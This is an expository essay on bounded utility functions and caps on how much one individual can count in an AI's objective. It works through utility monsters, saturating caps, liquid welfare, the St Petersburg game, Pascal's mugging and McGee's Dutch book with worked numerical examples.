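# Bounded Utility and Limits on How Much One Agent Can Count in an AI's Objective

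## Utility functions, adding them up, and the utility monster

A bounded utility function scores outcomes within fixed upper and lower limits. Philosophers and economists have argued over whether a rational agent's utility function should be bounded. The question also matters for the design of AI systems, because an AI that maximises a score with no upper limit may serve one individual at everyone else's expense, or bet everything on a remote chance of an enormous score. A related proposal limits how much any one individual can add to total utility, but doesn't limit the total itself.

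### Utility and gambles

A utility function gives each outcome a number that is higher the more someone prefers the outcome, or the better the outcome is. An agent rarely knows which outcome will follow from an act, so decision theorists rank acts by expected utility. They multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given the act, and add up the products. In symbols, EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o and P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A.

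The standard illustration, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but encumbered has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Carrying the umbrella gives a utility of 5 for certain, while leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should carry it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for carrying it. The choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as their order.

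Those gaps get their meaning from the agent's preferences over gambles, or lotteries. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if these preferences obey a few axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries, and its preferences can't run in a circle. For any outcome ranked between a better and a worse one, the agent must be indifferent between that outcome and some lottery over the other two. Finally, mixing the same third lottery into two others must never change which of the two the agent prefers.

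The function assigns 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for sure and taking a gamble with chance p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. For example, a walker who assigns 5 to carrying the umbrella, 0 to a soaking and 10 to free hands is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and a coin toss between free hands and a soaking. A walker who assigns 4, 2 and 8 ranks the outcomes in the same order but would accept more risk, since this walker is indifferent when the chance of free hands is only one in three.

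The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends is arbitrary. If the soaking is 3 and the free hands are 103, the first walker's umbrella becomes 53. Carrying it then scores 53 and leaving it 43, so the advice to carry it doesn't change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* entry on rivals to expected utility describes the utility function as "unique up to positive affine transformation", which means that multiplying all its values by one positive number and adding any constant doesn't change what it represents. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, differing only in their zero and the size of a degree. Rescaling can move a ceiling on utility up or down, but it can't create or remove one.

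### Preference and welfare

Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness. Contemporary decision theorists usually use it to mean preference, and preferences need not be selfish. A father may prefer dying to letting his child die. His utility function then assigns a higher number to the outcome in which he dies, although that outcome is a disaster for his welfare (how well his life goes for him).

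Philosophers disagree about whether a utility function built from a person's preferences over gambles measures that person's welfare, even when the preferences are purely self-interested. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that many readers took as a justification for adding up people's welfare. The philosopher Hilary Greaves describes the theorem in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. It starts from a fixed population, a ranking of lotteries for each individual by how good they are for that person, and an overall ranking. Suppose all these rankings obey the axioms of expected utility, and that a lottery is better overall if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Then a sum of the individuals' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, on suitably chosen scales, represents the overall ranking.

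Amartya Sen and John Weymark replied that this is a sum of gambling utilities, and that Harsanyi had given no reason to identify it with a sum of welfare. If someone's gambling utility is the square root of her welfare, her first 100 units of welfare add 10 to the sum and her next 100 add only about 4, though both improve her life equally. In Harsanyi's defence, Greaves argues that words such as "well-being" did not refer to one particular numerical scale before decision theory existed, so he was free to define them using gambles, and the remaining dispute is semantic. That may be right about the history of the word, but the designer of an AI still has to choose which quantity goes into the objective, the function the AI is to maximise. The woman in the example gets a different share of resources depending on that choice.

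### Adding different people's numbers

The simplest way to combine individuals' utilities is to add them up and prefer the outcome with the larger total. Another is to take the average. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, points out that the two methods rank outcomes the same way as long as the number of individuals stays constant, since the average is then the total divided by a fixed number. They can disagree when the number changes. If nine beings have utility 5 each and a tenth is added with utility 1, the total rises from 45 to 46 but the average falls from 5 to 4.6.

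Both methods face the same problem when the numbers come from preferences, because the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary. Suppose Alice and Bob must spend an evening together. Alice gives a concert 10 and a film 0, and Bob gives the concert 0 and the film 3. The concert wins by 10 to 3. But 30 represents Bob's liking for the film just as well as 3 does, and with 30 the film wins. Bob would make the same choices on either scale, including choices between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares treating Alice's 10 as equal to Bob's 10 to treating an A in differential equations as equal to an A in basket weaving.

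The choice of zero point matters less. Adding 50 to each of Bob's numbers raises the totals for the concert and the film equally, so it doesn't change which is higher. As Harsanyi notes, a sum over a fixed group therefore needs a common unit but not a common zero. If an act can create new individuals, the zero matters too, because a newcomer raises the sum only if their number is above zero.

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual views into a collective one, shows why a shared unit of utility matters. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a coherent group ranking while meeting some mild conditions. The rule must put x above y whenever everyone does, must ignore third options when it compares two, and must not make one person a dictator. Replacing each ranking with a utility function doesn't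 avoid the impossibility if each person's utility is measured in a separate unit, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. With a shared unit, the plain utilitarian sum satisfies all the conditions.

Many economists have doubted that such a unit exists. Lionel Robbins argued influentially in 1932 that different people's utilities cannot be meaningfully compared. Harsanyi acknowledged at the start of *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that the simple sum had not withstood criticism from Vilfredo Pareto's followers. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng reports that many of his colleagues still reject such comparisons, and argues that they are wrong to.

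Harsanyi answers the sceptics with an example from ordinary life. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert asks which friend would enjoy it most, and usually has an idea of the answer. Harsanyi describes such guesses as estimates based on a person's circumstances and on the temperament, education and experience that explain that person's tastes. Psychological laws that are the same for everyone would then determine the level of utility from these inputs. Nobody knows these laws well, so the estimates are often wrong, but the possibility of error does not make them meaningless. Harsanyi allows one kind of exception, where people claim great enjoyment from an esoteric form of abstract art that he does not enjoy, and he might have no way to tell whether they really feel it or are deceiving themselves. He thinks few decisions depend on such cases.

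Harsanyi's defence seems enough for a case like the concert tickets, but it does not supply a number that a machine can use. Whoever writes an objective has to choose a common unit, either by estimating welfare or by normalisation, which means rescaling everyone's utility function to a common range or spread. A careless choice can do a lot of damage. For example, if an AI accepts the numbers people report, anyone who multiplies their own by a thousand gets a thousand times the weight.

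### Nozick's utility monster

Even if the comparisons are sound, one individual may gain far more than others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined utility monsters, beings who gain enormously more utility from any sacrifice by others than the others lose. Utilitarianism then seems to require that everyone else be "sacrificed in the monster's maw", and Nozick took this as a reason to reject it.

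In a simple example, ten beings share 100 apples. Nine of them gain 1 unit of utility from each apple they get, and the tenth, the utility monster, gains 100 units from each.

| Division of the apples | Nine ordinary beings together | Monster | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None to the monster | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Ten to each being | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 | 109 |
| All to the monster | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

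Moving an apple from an ordinary being to the monster lowers the ordinary being's utility by 1 unit and raises the monster's by 100, so the sum keeps rising until the monster has every apple. Maximizing the average gives the same result, since every row has ten beings. Adding a million more ordinary beings wouldn't help either, because each apple can go to only one being, and the monster would gain more from it than any of them would.

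A hundredth apple is worth less than a first, but this protects the others only a little. Suppose the apples are divisible, each ordinary being's utility is the square root of the number of apples it gets, and the monster's is 100 times the square root of what it gets. The sum of utilities is greatest when an extra sliver of apple would add the same utility whoever got it, which happens when the monster has 10,000 times as much as each of the others. The monster then gets about 99.9 apples, and each of the nine others gets about a hundredth of one.

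Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), called Nozick's monster "a deep impossibility". He argued that to justify the misery of billions of people, its life would have to be millions of times as good as the best life anyone knows, which nobody can imagine even dimly. This objection has some force against a being of supreme happiness. But a monster only needs to be unusually sensitive to resources, which doesn't require an unimaginably good life. The allocation that maximizes the sum depends on how much each individual gains from the next apple, however well or badly off that individual is. If we subtract 20,000 from the monster's utility in every row of the table, its utility with all the apples is −10,000, far below anyone else's, and the sum is still greatest when it gets them all.

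Parfit also described a monster that he found easy to imagine. It consists of so many people with lives barely worth living that their total utility exceeds that of a much smaller, happier population. The opposite extreme is the Monstrous Conclusion, the claim that for any population there is a better one with only one member.

### When something maximises the sum

A utilitarian philosopher can answer Nozick by saying that utility monsters don't exist, and that a theory made for people need not give sensible results for them. That answer is less useful to an AI designer, because a maximiser chooses the available action with the highest score, however strange the outcome. If one outcome in a million contains a utility monster and that outcome scores highest, a thorough search will find it.

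A capable AI could also create a utility monster. If all ten beings in the example were ordinary, no division of the 100 apples would yield more than 100 units. But the AI could spend 20 apples' worth of resources building an eleventh being that gains 100 units per apple, and feeding it the remaining 80 would yield 8,000 units. If the objective counts the new being, the AI does best by building it and giving the original ten nothing. The being's sensitivity could come from efficient hardware, experience that runs faster than a human's, or longer and more intense pleasures. The AI would have to judge the inner life of a kind of mind nobody has met before, a problem much closer to Harsanyi's puzzle about abstract art than to his concert ticket example. If it overestimated what the being feels, the being would still get all 80 apples.

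All of this assumes that the system maximises a sum of individual utilities and can find or build the outcomes in question. A weaker system, or one with a different objective, might never come near them. But the danger grows with the system's ability, because a better optimiser gets closer to whatever its objective ranks highest.

Two worries motivate the proposals for limits. The first is that one individual can outweigh everyone else put together. The second is that a tiny chance of a huge payoff can outweigh a certain good. Expected utility multiplies each payoff by its probability, so if utility has no upper limit, a gamble with any nonzero chance of success can score higher than any certain good if its payoff is large enough.

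## What can be capped, and in what ways

Writers use "bounded utility" for four different limits: on how much welfare any being can have, on how much one individual's welfare counts, on how much value extra individuals can add, and on the whole objective. A designer who picks the wrong one may get no protection from the danger the limit was meant to prevent.

### Four limits with one name

A limit on welfare would be a fact about what minds can be like. In *The Monstrous Conclusion*, the philosopher Luca Stroppa describes the assumption that no being's welfare can rise above a certain level. On that assumption, a utility monster's welfare can't rise above that level either, and a plain sum of welfare needs no further rule. Philosophers disagree about whether a happy life can keep getting better for the person living it or eventually stops improving, however long it goes on. Stroppa finds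 the arguments for a limit unconvincing and thinks little is lost by working without one. A theory that handles unlimited welfare also handles limited welfare, since its users can ignore the cases above the limit.

An AI that relied on such a limit would have to be certain of it. Suppose the AI maximises a plain sum of welfare and is 99.9% confident that no being can have more than 1,000 units. It considers building a being that would have a trillion units if the limit doesn't exist. The 0.1% chance of that is worth a billion units in expectation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives a more extreme version, from Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson. If a gamble has infinite expected utility, so does any nonzero chance of playing it.

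A per-individual cap limits how much each individual's utility counts, so it doesn't depend on facts about minds. The objective becomes Σ g(uᵢ), where uᵢ is individual i's utility and g is a function that never exceeds some number c. A being near the cap can still become happier, but this adds little or nothing to the objective. Stroppa calls the amount an individual adds its "contributory value" and defends asymptotic prioritarianism, the view that contributory value approaches a limit without reaching it.

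An objective can limit the value of having more people. For example, it could multiply average utility by 1,000n/(n + 1,000), where n is the number of people. If everyone has a utility of 5, a thousand people score 2,500 and a million score about 4,995. No number of people at that level can reach 5,000. The value of better lives still has no limit, because the score rises in proportion to average utility. Raising everyone's utility from 5 to 5 million would multiply all these scores by a million.

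Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, distinguish additive theories, on which the value of a world is the sum of what each individual contributes, from non-additive ones such as the average view. A per-individual cap keeps the objective additive, because what each person adds depends only on that person. A limit on the total value that extra people can add makes the objective non-additive. If every extra person with a utility of 5 added the same positive amount, enough of them would pass any limit, so the amount each one adds has to depend on who else exists.

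A bounded objective limits the whole score. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* (Alice Blair, 2025) defines a bounded utility function as one with a maximum and a minimum, and defends the idea partly by introspection. When Blair tries to imagine a utopia, each improvement seems to bring it closer to an optimum, by smaller and smaller steps. Someone whose utility was the number of paperclips in the universe would not experience this, because each new paperclip would help as much as the last. That utility function is unbounded, even though every particular universe gets a finite score.

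### Which limits imply which

If an individual's welfare has a limit, that limit also caps what they can add to a plain sum, because they can't add more than the welfare they have. A cap only changes how much welfare counts, so it can apply even if welfare itself has no limit.

A per-individual cap bounds the total only if the number of individuals is also limited. With at most N individuals and a cap of c, the total can't exceed N × c, so ten individuals with a cap of 10 can't total more than 100. But if an AI can keep adding individuals who each count for at least 5, it can push the total past any number. Scarce matter and energy may limit how many individuals could ever exist, but that is another claim about the world, and the AI would again have to be certain of it.

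An upper cap on each being's utility leaves the score without a lower limit, even with a fixed population. If each being counts for its utility or 10, whichever is smaller, a being at −1,000,000 still counts for −1,000,000. An AI might then sacrifice everyone else to relieve one being's enormous suffering. A bounded objective also needs a floor, and a designer could add one by counting every utility below −10 as −10.

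An AI's objective may cap how much each person can add, and limit how much value can come from adding more people at any given level of utility, yet still have no bound on the total. Suppose an AI scores a population by the largest number h such that h people each have a utility of at least h. Universities use the same formula to rate scientists by their citations. Adding one person, or raising one person's utility, can increase this score by at most 1, and people with a utility of 5 can't raise it above 5, however many there are. But a population of a million people, each with a utility of a million, scores a million, and the score grows without limit as both the number of people and their utility rise. To bound the total, the limits for all levels of utility must fall below one fixed ceiling.

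A bounded objective limits what one individual can add to the distance between the floor and the ceiling, but this does very little to protect the others. Suppose the objective in the apple example is T/(T + 1,000), where T is the plain sum, so that it can never reach 1. Its value is 0.09 if the monster gets nothing, 0.52 if every being gets ten apples and 0.91 if the monster gets all of them, so an AI maximizing it still gives the monster every apple. Squeezing the total into a fixed range this way changes how an AI compares gambles, but not how it ranks outcomes that are certain.

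### Many Alices or one

Two weeks before the post on bounded utility functions, Blair published a post on population that in effect proposed a limit on how much the number of individuals could count. A reader, mhampton, replied that this wouldn't bound Blair's utility function, because one individual's utility could still grow without limit. The reader imagined a stranger asking for five dollars and promising to create a vast number of happy copies of Alice. Blair's limit would make that promise unattractive once the number of copies was large enough. But the stranger could instead promise to create a single copy of Alice with a vast amount of utility. Blair accepted the point and argued for a limit on the whole utility function.

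The four limits deal with these offers differently. In the table, a limit blocks an offer if the stranger can't keep making the offer more attractive by naming bigger numbers.

| Limit on | Many happy copies of Alice | One Alice with enormous utility |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare any being can have | Not blocked | Blocked, if the limit is certain |
| What one individual adds | Not blocked | Blocked |
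| The value of numbers | Blocked | Not blocked |
| The whole objective | Blocked | Blocked |

Suppose an AI has a per-individual cap of 10 and thinks there is one chance in a million that the stranger can deliver. An offer of one enormously happy Alice is then worth at most 0.00001 in expectation, whatever utility the stranger names. The stranger does better by offering a trillion copies who each count for 5, which is worth 5 million in expectation. If the AI instead limits only how much value the number of individuals can add, the stranger does better by offering one individual with enormous utility.

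### Formulas for a cap

The simplest cap is a hard cap, min(u, c), which is the smaller of an individual's utility u and the cap c. Each gain counts in full until u reaches c, and nothing counts after that.

Two common formulas for a saturating cap are c(1 − exp(−u/c)) and cu/(u + c). Both start at 0, rise almost as fast as u at first, and flatten out as they approach c. When u equals c, the exponential formula gives about 63% of the cap and the fraction gives half. To reach 99% of the cap, an individual needs a utility of 4.6c under the exponential formula and 99c under the fraction. The next table compares the three caps for c = 10. Its last column is a logarithm, 10 ln(1 + u/10), which also starts at 0 and has the same initial slope.

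| Utility u | Hard cap | Exponential cap | Fraction cap | Logarithm (not a cap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.93 | 3.33 | 4.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.32 | 5.00 | 6.93 |
| 20 | 10 | 8.65 | 6.67 | 10.99 |
| 100 | 10 | just under 10 | 9.09 | 23.98 |
| 1,000 | 10 | just under 10 | 9.90 | 46.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | just under 10 | just under 10 | 115.13 |

These saturating formulas are only safe for utilities of zero or more. With c = 10, the exponential formula turns a utility of −50 into about −1,474, so it greatly magnifies suffering. The fraction falls towards minus infinity as u falls towards −10. Below −10 it becomes positive, so a being with a utility of −20 counts for +20, twice the supposed maximum. Using cu/(|u| + c) instead solves both problems, because it always stays between −c and c.

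A logarithm has no upper limit, although it looks much like a saturating cap over the first few rows of the table. Both are concave, which means that each additional unit of utility adds less than the one before, but a concave function doesn't have to level off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Daniel Bernoulli's eighteenth-century proposal that the utility of money is its logarithm. Every doubling then adds the same utility, so going from $512 to $1,024 is worth as much as going from $2 to $4. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, which uses a base-ten logarithm, a prize of 10^1024 dollars has a utility of 1,024, and a larger prize always has a larger utility.

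If an objective applies the logarithm in the table to each individual, a thousand beings with 1,000 units each add about 46,151 in total. Alice alone, with 10^2006 units, adds about 46,167, more than all of them combined. Under any of the three caps, she would add no more than 10.

Economists often use a family of utility functions, some of which have a ceiling and some of which don't. The utility of consuming an amount x is x^(1−σ)/(1−σ), where σ (sigma) controls how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls. For σ = 1, economists use the logarithm instead. Utility has no ceiling when σ is above 0 and at most 1, and the appendix to *How Much Income Inequality Is Too Much?* (2020) uses these values under the heading "Non-Saturating, Concave Utility Functions". For example, σ = ½ gives 2√x. When σ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. For example, σ = 2 gives −1/x, which rises from −1 at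 x = 1 to −0.01 at x = 100 and never reaches 0, but falls without limit as x approaches zero.

The distinction between utility that levels off and utility that only grows more slowly dates to 1728. In a letter about a gamble with ever larger prizes, Gabriel Cramer wrote that twenty million coins would give him no more pleasure than ten million. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he knew this cap would be controversial, so he also suggested that the value of money might grow as its square root. That gives the gamble in his letter a finite expected utility, but Karl Menger showed in 1934 that for any utility function without an upper limit, a gamble with large enough prizes has infinite expected utility.

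### Sharing the apples under a cap

In the apple example, a hard cap of 10 units per being means that the monster, which gains 100 units per apple, reaches its cap with a tenth of an apple. The nine others reach theirs with ten apples each. The total is then 100, the highest possible for ten beings, and 9.9 apples are left over.

Nothing the AI does with those 9.9 apples changes the score. It could share them out, let them rot or give them all to the monster, whose actual utility would then rise from 10 to 1,000. A designer who cares about waste has to add a tie-breaking rule. The spare apples would also be useful if the AI could use them for new agents that the objective counts.

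The saturating caps leave no apples over, because every being always gains something from a little more. The AI divides the apples so that an extra sliver would raise the score equally whoever got it, which gives these results:

| What the objective adds up | Monster's apples | Each ordinary being's apples | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain utilities | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard cap of 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 9.9 |
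| Exponential cap of 10 | 0.57 | 11.05 | 0 |
| Fraction cap of 10 | 1.99 | 10.89 | 0 |
| Logarithm (not a cap) | 18.91 | 9.01 | 0 |

The logarithm does surprisingly well here. The monster gets only about twice as much as each of the others, although nothing limits what it can add. The logarithm doesn't fail at a hundredfold advantage, only at astronomical utilities like those in the Alice example. A designer who expects only moderate monsters might therefore be satisfied with a concave function without a cap, but an AI that can search for or build extreme beings needs a cap.

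Stroppa objects to the sudden change at a hard cap's threshold. Suppose the cap is 10, and one being has a utility of 9.99 and another has 10. Raising the first by 0.01 improves the score, while raising the second by a million does nothing, although the two started out almost equally well off. Under a saturating cap, a small benefit to either being would improve the score by almost the same amount. A saturating cap still has a threshold when calculated on a computer, though far above the cap, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Once u passes about 38 times c, standard 64-bit arithmetic rounds the exponential formula to exactly c.

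The hard cap has the advantage that it does not change ordinary trade-offs. Suppose an AI can raise one being from 0 to 4 or another from 5 to 10. Under a hard cap of 10, these gains count as 4 and 5, so the AI chooses the larger one. Under the exponential cap they count as 3.30 and 2.39, so it chooses the smaller gain for the worse-off being. Many people would welcome that result, but it comes from a view about fairness that is unrelated to the problem of monsters. If there are only 50 apples, an AI using the hard cap gives the monster its tenth of an apple and treats every division of the rest as equally good, provided that no ordinary being gets more than ten, whereas the saturating caps favour equal shares among the nine ordinary beings.

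### A cap in use

Auction theorists already use an objective with a hard cap on each individual. Dobzinski and Paes Leme (2013) introduced it as "liquid welfare" in *Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets*. It adds up min(vᵢ, Bᵢ) over the bidders, where vᵢ is the value bidder i places on the goods received and Bᵢ is the bidder's budget. A bidder who receives a painting they value at a million dollars but has a budget of only a thousand adds only a thousand to the total. If bidders are competing for shares of a divisible good, the best allocation gives the good to the bidder with the highest value per unit until that bidder's total value equals their budget, then moves on to the next, just as the AI fed the monster before the others.

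These caps are higher for richer bidders. Dobzinski and Paes Leme think this makes sense for advertising but say it would be "morally repugnant" for hospital beds. A designer of a general-purpose objective would have to decide whether everyone gets the same cap, and in what unit. Rescaling everyone's utilities to a common range is one way to give everyone the same cap.

Dobzinski and Paes Leme also found that a bidder who values the good more can get less of it. In their example, three bidders compete for one unit of a divisible good. The first has a value of 1 per unit and a budget of ¼, the second has a value of 2 and a budget of 1, and the third has a budget of 1 and a value that varies. If the third bidder's value is below 1, the best allocation gives them a quarter of the good. If it is between 1 and 2, they get half. Above 2, they are served first but reach their cap sooner, so with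 a value of 10 they get only a tenth. No auction in which honest bidding is always the best strategy can produce this allocation.

The apple example has the same problem. A monster that admits to gaining 100 units per apple is guaranteed a tenth of an apple, while a monster that passes for an ordinary being gets ten apples. A cap removes the incentive a plain sum creates for extreme exaggeration, but it can reward people for hiding how easily they reach the limit.

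Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis (2026) write in *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* that liquid welfare has since become the standard measure for auctions in which bidders' values exceed their budgets. Their main example is online advertising, where companies give an automated bidder a budget and let it bid for them. They cap each bidder's expected value at the bidder's budget. A designer could instead cap the value of each possible outcome and then take the expectation.

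When the odds are long, it makes a large difference whether an AI caps a being's utility before or after taking the expectation. Suppose the cap is 10 and a gamble offers one being a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million units of utility. The being's expected utility is 10, so if the AI caps the expectation, the gamble counts for the full 10, as much as a guaranteed 10 units. If the AI caps the outcome first, the prize counts for 10 and the gamble for 0.00001.

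## Why an objective without an upper limit goes wrong under small probabilities

If an objective has no upper limit, an AI can value a gamble more than any prize it could win. Philosophers have discussed one such gamble, the St Petersburg game from Cramer's letter, since the eighteenth century.

### The St Petersburg game

A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. If the first tails comes on toss n, the player wins 2^n. Suppose the prizes are units of utility, so that it makes no difference how quickly people tire of money. The chance that the first tails comes on toss n is 1/2^n, so the expected utility of the game is

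½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum grows without limit, so an agent that maximises expected utility should give up any finite amount to play once, even though the player wins 512 or less in 511 games out of 512.

The game's value comes from very long runs of heads. If the casino can't pay more than 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, the first forty terms add 1 each and all the longer runs together add 1 more, so the game is worth only 41. An objective with a hard cap of 2^40 gives the game the same value.

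Without an upper limit, the agent values the game above any finite prize. Every prize is finite, so whatever the agent wins, it would give back the prize and pay a fee to play again, and the casino could repeat this offer forever.

It doesn't help to reply that no casino could pay such prizes, since even a tiny chance of playing has infinite expected utility.

### Pascal's mugging

An unbounded objective also causes trouble when every payoff is finite and there is only one offer. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, described a case called Pascal's mugging, named after Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven justifies believing in God. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* objects to the wager that one can imagine, for any act, a god who rewards it with infinite utility, so every act has infinite expected utility. This objection doesn't apply to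 a mugger who offers finite rewards.

In a 2009 dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return twice the money the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger answers that if there is even a one in a thousand chance that he is honest, Pascal should accept an offer of two thousand times the money. Pascal says he finds the larger promise even less likely. The mugger keeps raising the offer, and when it reaches 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life, Pascal hands over the wallet.

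Pascal is right that larger promises deserve less belief, but a promise can grow much faster than the doubts about it. Suppose an AI becomes a thousand times more sceptical each time the mugger adds a 9 to the exponent:

| Promised utility | Chance that the promise is true | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 10^−12 | 0.001 |
| 10^99 | 10^−15 | 10^84 |
| 10^999 | 10^−18 | 10^981 |
| 10^9999 | 10^−21 | 10^9978 |

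If the wallet is worth 1 unit, the AI turns down the smallest promise and accepts all the others. To turn down 10^99 units, it would have to put the chance that the mugger is honest below 1 in 10^99. Yudkowsky's mugger uses a far larger number, threatening to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he gets five dollars. In this notation, 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 3^27 or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. The fourth arrow adds only one character but makes the number far larger again.

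Philosophers call an agent fanatical if it would give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough payoff. An agent that maximises the expectation of an unbounded utility function is always fanatical, since a chance p of any payoff above u/p has higher expected utility than a certain good worth u. Suppose an AI's objective is the number of happy people who will ever live. It can secure a future with 10^16 of them, or press a button that has a one in a million chance of producing 10^23 and otherwise kills everyone. The AI presses the button because the expected number of happy people is then 10^17, ten times as many as in the secure future.

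This matters even without a mugger, because an AI can think of such possibilities for every action available to it. Its choice between two ordinary plans could then depend on which is slightly more likely to please an imaginary being with vast powers.

A bounded objective prevents this if the limit is low enough. If the AI's score can't rise more than 1,000 units above its present value, a promise with a 10^−15 chance of being kept is worth at most 10^−12 units, however large the promised reward. With a limit of 10^20 units, the same promise could be worth 100,000 units, and the AI would still hand over the wallet.

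### Changing the probabilities instead

A designer who wants to keep the objective unbounded could tell the AI to treat every chance below one in a million as zero. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers this in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) and finds the resulting behaviour bizarre, because mixing gambles together can push a chance below the threshold and reverse the agent's preference. For example, suppose the AI can give up 1 unit for a 1.5-in-a-million chance of winning 10 million units. The gamble is worth 15 units, so the AI accepts. Now suppose it must decide before a coin toss whether to take the gamble if the coin lands heads. Its chance of winning is now only 0.75 in a million, which it treats as zero, so it declines, even though it would accept if it could wait until the coin had landed heads.

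The threshold can also lead an AI to overlook serious dangers. Suppose a million independent hazards each have one chance in ten million of destroying a city. The chance that at least one of them does so is nearly 10%, but an AI that applies the threshold to each hazard separately ignores them all.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2007 post, the economist Robin Hanson proposed what others have called a leverage penalty. If a story gives only one person power over the fate of n people, the AI should start with a probability of at most about 1/n that it is that person. A promise to save n lives is then worth at most about n × 1/n = 1 life, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

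Yudkowsky noted that the penalty makes the AI almost impossible to convince. Suppose the mugger promises to save 10^99 lives and then tears open the sky to prove his powers. If this is a trillion times more likely when the mugger is honest, the AI still gives his story a chance of at most about 10^−87. It would have to doubt a well-supported theory in physics just as strongly if the theory implied that the AI's choices could affect 10^99 future people. Christiano also argues that the penalty doesn't help when the utilities belong to whole universes. If a universe could contain 3↑↑↑3 people whose fate hangs on one decision, it could also contain 3↑↑↑3 people in ordinary situations who all decide in similar ways, which would make the stakes as large without giving anyone special influence.

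Refusing to pay might also please some other powerful being, but this removes the problem only if the enormous payoffs on each side cancel exactly. If paying raises the chance of a payoff of 10^99 units by one trillionth of its starting value of 10^−15, the difference is worth 10^72 units in expectation.

Some people may be willing to accept fanaticism and pay the mugger. They still need a way to rank their options, and the remaining arguments cast doubt on whether they can have one.

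### Bets that look good one at a time

In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee published *An Airtight Dutch Book*. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look favourable to the person taking them but together guarantee a loss. McGee's bets depend on when a fair coin first lands tails, and the prizes are again units of utility. Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, gives them these stakes:

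| First tails | Chance | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Bet 5 | All bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 1/2 | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 2 | 1/4 | −1 | +12 | −12 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 3 | 1/8 | −1 | 0 | +32 | −32 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 4 | 1/16 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +80 | −80 | −1 |
| Never | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Each bet has an expected value of 1 unit (for bet 2, ½ × (−4) + ¼ × 12 = 1), so an agent that maximises expected utility accepts every bet. But whenever tails comes up, the agent has a net loss of 1 unit, because it loses its winnings on the next bet. If tails never comes up, it loses 1 unit on bet 1.

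The casino moves the winnings into ever less likely outcomes. After twenty bets, the agent has about one chance in a million of winning 22 million units, and otherwise loses 1. Its expected gain is 20 units. Each further bet raises the expected gain by 1 and halves the chance of winning anything, and once the series is complete the agent has no chance of winning. With an upper limit on utility, the casino eventually can't offer a large enough prize. If no gain can be worth more than 100 units, for example, the casino can't offer bet 5, which has to pay 192 if the first tails comes on toss 5.

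McGee concluded that a rational agent's utility function must be bounded. He conceded that mortals never make infinitely many bets, but wrote, as quoted in *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, that it would be surprising if rationality depended on having only finitely many choices. Someone who dismisses the infinite series of bets as impossible has to accept a standard of rationality that works only because the number of choices is finite.

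Lopez-Wild thinks the size of the stakes causes the problem. The expected winnings from the first n bets are n, which grows without limit, while the whole series is worth −1. If the running total of wins and losses always stayed within fixed limits, the expected value of the first n bets would approach that of the whole series. He regards McGee's stakes as unrealistic because real gamblers have limited funds. An AI with an unbounded objective would again have to be certain that such stakes are unrealistic.

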